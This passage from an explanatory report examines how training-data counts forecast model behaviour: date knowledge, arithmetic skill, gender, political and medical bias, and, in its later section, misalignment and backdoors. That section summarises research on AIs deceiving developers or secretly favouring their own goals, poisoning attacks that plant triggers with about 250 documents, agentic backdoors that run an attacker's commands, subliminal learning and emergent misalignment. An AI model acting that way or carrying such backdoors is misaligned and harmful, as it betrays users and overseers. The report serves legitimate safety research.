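The exact-phrase counts came within two years of both models in each stage. The sentence counts were four or five years too low in the first stage, but they correctly indicated that the implied year would rise. The exact-phrase counts may have worked better because they matched the prompt, whereas a sentence can mention a year that doesn't set the verb's tense.

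Neither model consistently gave the most frequent year. The answers in the table are averages, and after the second stage the smaller model's answers to different prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years. Post-training then made both models answer 2023, the most frequent year in the post-training data. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this step with every year in the data shifted by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. When they removed all the years, the model answered 2021.

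The model's stated year and implied year both seem to show which year it treats as the current one, but they can depend on different text. A forecaster would need the post-training data to predict the stated year and the pretraining data to predict the implied year. Telling a specially trained version of the model which year it was changed the stated year to the exact target in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year in only 1.7%.

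### Documents that show how

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of a model's responses. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

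They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure on them.

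A partial search of the sample found intermediate or final results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The model had evidently not relied much on those documents.

The influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. For slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with slope questions that used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions, because a document about the height of Mount Everest doesn't help a model answer when a library opened.

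The pattern was also mostly absent from questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar appearance cannot fully explain it. However, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the solutions were formatted.

A model that learns a general procedure from worked examples can solve a sum that appears nowhere in its training text. This does not contradict the results on frequent numbers, because the model could still apply the procedure less reliably to numbers that it represents poorly. Razeghi and colleagues studied which inputs caused errors, while Ruis and colleagues studied which documents supported solutions to problems that the models could usually solve.

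The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data. The full data might include rare documents that state the answers and have much more influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant to the questions. They ignored the fine-tuning data. They also tested only simple mathematics, so other kinds of reasoning may depend on different text.

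### What to count

To forecast whether a model will acquire a skill, a developer should start by counting documents that demonstrate the procedure, such as worked solutions, explanations and working code. Their share of the training text also matters, as it did when Chan and colleagues taught a small model to compare countries.

These documents are difficult to find. Ruis and colleagues print two influential examples for the slope questions, a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice question that writes the formula as a fraction. A search for the exact formula in one would miss the other. A classifier or a language model could recognize both, and Ruis and colleagues used a larger Cohere model to help them read the top documents. But running such a model over trillions of tokens would be expensive, so a developer might have to run it on a random sample instead.

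Counting a broad category such as code is easier but less informative. Material from the question-and-answer network StackExchange made up about ten times as large a share of the most influential documents for the mathematical questions as of the training data. It was also overrepresented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' solutions. The total amount of code therefore does not show whether adding more would help with a particular skill.

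The developer should count demonstrations of the skill in the form people will use. Counts of addition in digits may poorly predict addition in words, and counts of the exact phrase predicted OLMo 2's verb tenses better than counts of looser matches did. If a pattern holds only some of the time, the developer should also measure how often it holds, as Aoyama and colleagues did for repeated pairs. Counts of the skill's ingredients become useful once a model has the skill, to predict which questions it will still get wrong.

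None of these studies counted demonstrations in a corpus and then predicted how well a new model would perform. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. When Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. A direct test would be to record predicted scores, then train several models on text with the same frequencies of numbers but different amounts of worked arithmetic.

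## Forecasting social and political bias

Social biases are easier to count in pretraining data than skills are, because many stereotypes link two things that a program can search for, such as a gender and an occupation. To forecast whether a model will write about a nurse as a woman, researchers count how often female words ("she", "mother") and male words ("he", "father") occur near "nurse" in the corpus. They convert these counts to shares and compare them with the shares in texts the model writes about nurses. The same method can cover medical and political bias if researchers count disease names or policy positions instead of occupations.

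### Two measures of bias

Suppose that F female words and M male words occur near an occupation. The female share in the corpus is

S = F / (F + M).

Let G be the share of the model's texts about that occupation that describe a woman. If the model copied the corpus perfectly, G would equal S for every occupation.

The association score measures how far the shares are from an even split:

association score = average of |S − 0.5| over all occupations.

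It is 0 if every occupation is half female and 0.5 if each one occurs with words of only one gender. Replacing S with G gives the model's score.

Amplification measures the change from the corpus to the model:

amplification = average of (G − S) over all occupations.

A positive value means women appear more often in the model's writing than in the corpus. The table shows both measures for two invented models and a corpus with only two occupations.

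| | Nurse, female share | Carpenter, female share | Association score | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 70% | 15% | 0.275 | – |
| Model A | 80% | 5% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 0.275 | −10 points |

Model A exaggerates both stereotypes, but the two changes cancel out, so its amplification is zero. Model B writes about women less often in both jobs. Its association score stays the same because the gender split moves closer to even among nurses and further from even among carpenters. A forecaster therefore needs both amplification and the association score, and preferably also the share of women in each occupation.

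### Occupations in OLMo 7B

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to OLMo 7B and its public corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was also lower in Dolma than in the corresponding US jobs.

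The researchers then gave the base model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 responses to each under four settings for choosing words. They also tested two post-trained versions, collecting over 3 million responses in total, or about 1 million per version. They kept only the responses whose gendered words were all male or all female.

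The base model's shares of women correlated strongly with Dolma's across prompts and settings. Counting could therefore predict fairly well which occupations the model would treat as more female than others, but it predicted the overall level less accurately. The share of women was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the responses than in Dolma, and it was lower in all 22 occupational sectors except cleaning.

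Thaler and colleagues call this amplified bias, even though the amplification measure is negative, because women were already underrepresented in most occupations and became even rarer. The model did not exaggerate every stereotype, since women's share fell by 5.6 points in personal care, which Dolma associates more with women. The association score rose from 0.25 to 0.35, but a uniform 8.5-point fall in women's share would account for about 0.06 of this increase, because most occupations started with a male majority.

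Part of the fall may come from how the researchers counted, because they included corpus sentences with words of both genders but discarded responses with both. If every response contained two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female, 9% of responses would contain two female words and 49% two male ones. The female share of the remaining responses would then be 16%, not 30%. In real text the two words often refer to the same person, which makes the effect smaller, but discarding mixed responses would still make a male majority look larger.

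The pronoun-swapping experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is stronger evidence that the text causes the bias than this correlation is. They swapped pronouns even when the pronouns referred to someone other than the worker, and the bias shrank for both typically male and typically female professions. Even loose co-occurrence therefore identifies text that contributes to the bias.

A study of image models gives a rough idea of how much bias such counts can explain. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled the perceived gender of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned images. They counted how often men and women appeared with particular terms in the captions. A linear fit on these counts accounted for 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP, which matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The researchers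 fitted the line to models that were already trained, so a forecast made before training would probably be less accurate.

### What post-training changes

The two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B behaved very differently from the base model. The SFT version had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The Instruct version had the same fine-tuning, followed by preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

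| | Average change in women's share from Dolma | Association score |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B base | −8.5 points | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | +10.5 points | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | +27.1 points | 0.25 |

The Instruct version has the same association score as Dolma only because the score ignores direction. Dolma underrepresents women in most occupations, while the Instruct version overrepresents them. The Instruct version's shares of women by occupation were also less closely correlated with Dolma's than the base model's were. Some of the old pattern remained, since women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

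The tuning data do not explain this change in a simple way. In the fine-tuning data, 61% of gendered associations with occupations were male, which is more balanced than in Dolma. The preference data also leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the more stereotyped answers increased the number of women in its responses. If they are right, a forecaster should compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones, because a count of all the answers would wrongly suggest a shift towards men.

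In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked the same bias through stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. They asked the base model and three successive post-trained versions to write short life stories of people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender in the prompt. A classifier labeled the person's gender in each of the 9,600 stories. It was correct on 90.5% of a separate set of stories whose prompts did state the gender.

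The odds of a female character (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters in an occupation are women, these ratios raise the share of women to 70%, 73% and 76%. If the base model's share is 10%, the ratio of 3.14 raises it to only 26%. Most of the increase occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The uncertainty ranges for the three ratios overlap widely, so the evidence for a further rise at each later stage is weaker.

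The fine-tuning data contained 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. If the model had followed these totals, the odds might have risen by a factor of about 1.08, far below 2.31. Most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, which would suggest a fall in the odds instead. However, Gadhia and colleagues labeled the gender linked to each occupation using only the users' messages. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write the assistant's answers, so counting the genders linked to occupations in those answers might have explained more.

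Post-training raised the number of female characters across occupations, but occupational stereotypes persisted through all three stages. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

Both studies had to word their prompts differently for the base models, so some of the change may come from the prompts. Wording may also help explain why the two base models differed. OLMo 7B underrepresented women, but the OLMo 3 base model overrepresented them relative to the US workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues had told the OLMo 3 model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. They did not count gendered words in its pretraining corpus, so the corpus may also be part of the explanation.

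Gender shares also don't measure how a model describes men and women. When the prompt stated the gender, the OLMo 3 base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, but after fine-tuning, the stories about men were more varied.

### Political positions

Supporters and opponents of a policy use many of the same terms, so a list of words is not enough to count political positions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, instead used language models to classify samples from six English-language training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by an average of 3.16 to 1, but the ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the four pretraining datasets, and 4.46 and 6.28 in the two post-training ones. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the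 post-training ones had a clear leaning.

The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a test on US news, so the true ratios may be higher. But a ratio of left to right does not show what a model will answer about a particular policy. For that, the researchers had another model label whether each document supported or opposed positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. They scored each dataset on each issue as

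stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

where the terms are numbers of documents. A stance of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it.

They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. Across the eight issues, the OLMo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in its main pretraining dataset. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's result was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid. For the post-trained versions of OLMo 3, the correlations with their own tuning data were 0.93 to 0.96.

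These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points. The stances of the pretraining datasets also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's stances would therefore probably correlate well with those of a corpus it was not trained on, so these counts, like counts of facts, are of little help in choosing between web corpora.

On each issue, all six datasets leaned the same way, so a forecast based on direction alone would have been the same for every model. But Pythia leaned slightly toward restrictive migration policy, while OLMo 3 and Falcon2 leaned against it. Correlation also ignores how strong a model's positions are, since doubling all of its stances would leave the correlation unchanged. Ceron and colleagues did not retrain any models on altered data, so they do not claim that the documents caused the stances.

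### When the input outweighs the counts

Counts can forecast a model's default output when its input is ambiguous, but other information in the input may override that default. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied this in systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, for example, a system must use either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato" for "become". The English words do not show which is right, but the speaker's voice may provide a clue.

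The researchers counted both forms of each such word in the systems' training data. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of the occurrences, depending on the language. They also checked whether one system, a transformer, chose the more common form. When it used a feminine form, that form was the rarer of the two in 86% to 92% of cases. Predicting that the transformer would always choose the more common form would have been right for only 56% of the words in Spanish, 59% in French and 57% in Italian.

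Conti and colleagues replaced the system's representation of the audio with zeros to test which gender it predicts without information from the voice. It gave the masculine form an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than the form's share of the training data. Conformers, which have a different design, gave it 63% to 64% after training on the same collection of talks, less than its share. A system's design can therefore amplify or reduce the masculine majority in its training data, so counting the forms in that data is not enough to predict which will happen.

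The transformer's mistakes still reflect the masculine majority in the data. It chose the right gender for 91% to 94% of the masculine words but only 77% to 81% of the feminine ones. A forecaster who knew the overall counts could have predicted that the system would misgender women more often, but not which words it would get wrong.

### Bias relative to the corpus and to the world

A model can copy its corpus faithfully and still give a false picture of the world. For any group's share, the two kinds of bias are related by

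model − world = (corpus − world) + (model − corpus).

Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation but make up 25% of its mentions in the corpus. If the base model's share of women is 17%, it is 23 points below the real figure, with 15 points coming from the corpus and 8 from the model. If post-training then raises the share to 52%, the model is 12 points above the real figure, although the corpus has not changed.

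A developer can measure the gap between the corpus and the world before training. Since base models tend to follow their corpora, this gives a reasonable forecast of which groups a base model will underrepresent and where the problem will be worst. But a forecast based only on corpus counts assumes that the model will match the corpus, and the developer would have to use earlier models to estimate how far it will differ.

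Associations in medical text can differ greatly from real-world disease rates. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared in the Pile within 50 to 250 tokens of words for racial, ethnic and gender groups. They also measured the probability that models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a certain group. Models trained only on the Pile ranked the groups in line with the counts, regardless of the models' size or architecture. These rankings often disagreed with real disease rates in the United States, which the researchers could obtain for only 15 of the diseases.

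Some of this agreement may have little to do with disease, because a group word that is common throughout the corpus tends to rank high for every disease, in both the counts and the model. The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", where "white" does not refer to race, because Chen and colleagues found that software for separating the two meanings was too slow for so much text.

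Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, found a similar distortion in RedPajama, an open corpus built to resemble the training data of the first Llama model. Of the racial and ethnic terms within a 100-word window around mentions of 18 diseases, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% referred to white people, who make up about 58%. One possible reason is that writers often mention a patient's race only when the patient is not white, which would distort the corpus even if every sentence in it were true.

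The researchers compared these counts with patient descriptions written by GPT-4 and found mixed results. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients with high blood pressure far more than the corpus did. It also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the corpus underrepresented. The mismatch could come from post-training or from differences between this corpus and GPT-4's, which OpenAI has not published. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that a model might link a group to a disease through a third idea, such as poverty, and a count of direct co-occurrences would miss that link.

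Bias in a model's decisions is even harder to forecast. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested whether models' tendency to prescribe opioids changed with the patient's background. Models trained on HC4, a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens, overprescribed for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and underprescribed for elderly ones. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns, and the researchers describe the differences as often unpredictable. Counting how often each group appears near the word "opioid" would not distinguish mentions of pain relief from mentions of addiction or a refused prescription.

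## Forecasting misaligned and planted behaviors

A model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown is misaligned, meaning that it acts against their intentions. Such behavior is harder to count in pretraining data than pronouns near the word "nurse", because few documents record a real AI system behaving this way. But many documents discuss the possibility, including science fiction, news reports and research on AI safety. A forecaster could count these discussions, on the theory that a model that identifies as an AI will behave like the AIs described in its pretraining data. Researchers call the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

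### Training on text about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. One model used this text unchanged. For another, the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned AI or menacing non-human characters, about 9% of the total, with others. For the rest, they added synthetic documents, written by language models, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one set of these documents and well in the other. When the researchers spread a set throughout training, it made up about 1% of the tokens.

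The misalignment test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question tells the model that it is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four prompt formats and both orders of the answers.

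The table shows scores on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, essays and podcasts. The post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
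| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, as would always picking the first answer. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, and this model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, so its score may partly reflect confusion rather than an inclination to misbehave. The scores of 9% and 74% are much clearer evidence that text about AI can change which action a model picks.

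The amount of text was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Models that got synthetic documents throughout training were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, 11 times as many as models that got them only in a short extra stage at the end. Yet in the base models, documents about bad AI raised the score by only 6 percentage points when they were spread throughout training, compared with 29 points when they came at the end. Forgetting may be part of the reason, since Chang, Park and colleagues found that models gradually lose facts as they train on other text, but Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation.

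### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with text about good AI added throughout pretraining shrank from 36 points to 25. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models scored 35% and 13%. Training on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions left the scores roughly unchanged.

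The effect of documents about bad AI is harder to forecast because it depended on when they appeared in training. When they were spread throughout training, the post-trained model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, but when they came at the end, it was more misaligned. A forecaster who assumed that more text about bad AI leads to worse behavior would have been right only in the second case. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

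Developers can also reach a low score in other ways. With the same instruction, the post-trained OLMo 2 7B scored 8%, slightly better than the models with good AI added.

### What the synthetic documents leave uncertain

The researchers generated the documents from the test questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question, so some of the effect could come from the training text resembling the test. As a check, they wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook. Adding documents about good AI throughout training still lowered the base model's score on these questions from 40% to 6%, while adding documents about bad AI throughout had no effect. But the textbook questions have the same format as the others and cover similar risks, so they only test whether the effects extend to questions slightly different from the ones used to generate the documents.

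Ordinary writing about AI is also much less direct. When Tice and colleagues instead added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include friendly AI characters, this worked far worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest this is because most of the text in a story is plot and scenery. A count of favorable mentions of AI would not capture this difference.

The filtered model provides the most direct evidence about natural text. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, whether favorable, neutral or hostile, so the fall from 45% to 31% does not show that hostile portrayals were responsible. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

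The questions measure which of two written options a model picks, not what it does when it has tools and a task. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that the misaligned option is easy to recognize, so a model could avoid it in a test and still misbehave elsewhere.

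### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

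On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On all seven chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third copy, and on five of them the two scored about the same as each other. On tests of the model acting as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making alignment more salient to the model. The experiment added the documents after pretraining and used fewer of them, so it does not rule out a larger effect from pretraining itself.

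In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where the model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

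The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The changed examples, which totaled fewer than 100,000 tokens, had more effect on the model's actions than the 190 million tokens of earlier text. A forecast based on that earlier text would have correctly predicted the model's statements about the charter but not its actions.

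The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. But post-training varies, and Tice and colleagues found that large differences between models can remain even after identical post-training.

### A near-constant number of planted documents

An attacker could try to plant a behavior in a model by publishing web pages that developers might collect as training data. The aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

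Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 of these documents had a similar effect at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the behavior.

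The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A forecaster who treated 0.0035% as the threshold would have expected the largest model to need about 5,400 documents, which is too high by a factor of more than 20. This error would grow with the size of the corpus.

Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed, and the number of planted documents still mattered far more than their share of the training data. They found the same in fine-tuning and in Pythia models with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

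Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behavior, in which an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then post-trained each model on clean data. With one kind of trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for the one with 1.7 billion and 93% for the one with 4 billion. With another kind of trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

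All three models saw the same amount of planted text, so neither its number of tokens nor its share can explain these differences. A forecaster would also need to know the model's size and the kind of trigger. Testing the base model would have given little warning, because the backdoor mostly emerged when fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary prompts.

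### Why facts seem to need a share and backdoors a number

The threshold frequency for facts is a share of the text, which seems to conflict with a fixed number of planted documents. Part of the conflict disappears when the model and the corpus grow together. If the corpus grows in proportion to model size N while the threshold share falls as N^(−1.152), as in Gu and colleagues' experiments, the number of mentions a fact needs is proportional to

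N × N^(−1.152) = N^(−0.152).

A model 22 times larger would need about 63% as many mentions to learn a fact, so the number of mentions needed should also stay fairly constant across the sizes that Souly and colleagues compared.

This calculation cannot explain the runs in which only the amount of clean text changed. If the planted documents' share of the data determined the backdoor's strength, adding clean text should have weakened the backdoor. It did not, possibly because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

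Rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the names in Gu and colleagues' invented biographies were rare too. But their model had to learn separate details about hundreds of thousands of people, while every planted document teaches the same rule. A single rule takes little capacity and improves many predictions, so a model may learn it even when the planted documents make up a tiny share of the text. This is an inference, since neither study compared facts and backdoors in the same model.

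Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a much simpler case, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They prove that a small share of planted examples barely changes the neuron's accuracy on clean inputs. They also show that if the planted share falls by a factor of 100, a neuron with fixed features needs a trigger ten times stronger, while one that learns its features needs a trigger only about three times stronger. The theory helps explain why a small share can work, but it does not predict that a constant number of planted examples is enough, because the share still affects how strong the trigger must be.

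### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A forecaster who knows the trigger can at least search for it. In subliminal learning, the training data never mentions the behavior, so searching for it finds nothing. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned a "student" model on lists of numbers generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too.

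The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026. Misalignment can also pass between models this way. Nature Asia reports that students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The mechanism remains unclear, and most of the traits studied were simple preferences, such as for animals and trees.

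*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Testing the student only for the teacher's trait may therefore not be enough, and a forecast would have to cover traits that the teacher was never told to have.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't matter much in pretraining. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining. It appeared only with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains added ones, and it was weak when very few or very many were added.

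The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from its fine-tuning, but in 13% when there was no system prompt. However, Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small models. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in larger OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method.

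### Narrow training that spreads

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned. Counting the insecure programs would show that something was wrong with the data, but not that the model would also misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

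Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the model pretrained with added documents about good AI. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, that model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship. Its low misalignment score before fine-tuning would have been a poor predictor of its behavior afterward.

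The pretraining text may still affect how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data that varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. As that share increased, the rate of misalignment in other areas after narrow fine-tuning rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Even the lowest share is far higher than any likely in a real corpus, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of small differences between corpora.

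Fine-tuning does not always have such effects. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on datasets that included both flawed and harmless examples, then measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. In the held-out test cases, a given failure increased meaningfully about 22% of the time. The dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of failure. This is encouraging for forecasting from data, if forecasters can work out which features of a dataset matter.

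Those features may be hard to see. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even examples appropriate in their original context can misalign a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues assembled 6,575 fine-tuning datasets with side effects meant to surprise a human reader. Machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects of 64 datasets correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model did better. Outside experiments, a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which became known only after the model's release.

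Most of the evidence on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, in which a small dataset can be most or all of the training data. In pretraining, the same examples would be scattered among billions of others, which could weaken or remove their effect. Even in the experiment that varied the pretraining data, the researchers measured the spread of misalignment only after narrow fine-tuning.

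## Forecasting from a model's own reading of the data and from small runs

In the experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers carried a preference for owls that counting words cannot detect. A forecaster who suspects a hidden signal like this can instead run the text through an existing model and measure how the text affects its internal representations, or train small models on the text and see what they learn.

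### Simulating the effect of training

*From Data to Behavior* describes a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which imitates fine-tuning without changing the model's parameters. When a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers run the original model on each of the n training examples and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They then average these over the whole dataset:

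h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Next, they ask the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is. While it answers, they add the average to its own hidden state a at each layer:

a′ = a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the effect. They sample ten answers to each question and count how many mention, say, pandas. If pandas come up more often than usual, they predict that fine-tuning on the data will make the model like pandas more.

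The researchers tested this on datasets designed to make a model favor pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Human and automated screening had removed everything visibly related to these topics. GPT-4o found no sign of the bias, even when told how subliminal learning works. The table shows how often three models named the favored item.

| Model | Topic | Before fine-tuning | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning |
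|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Panda | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | New York City | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Panda | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New York City | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

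The forecasts got the direction right in six of the eight cases, but often got the size wrong. The worst forecast was for Qwen3-14B's preference for New York City. Fine-tuning on a neutral dataset also lowered that preference, to 0.8%, so the hidden bias probably didn't cause most of the drop.

The researchers also used MDF to forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses to 200 attack prompts after fine-tuning on each of four other datasets. MDF correctly predicted an increase for all four. It predicted larger increases for the two sets of harmless instructions than for the two sets of computer code, but the code led to larger increases.

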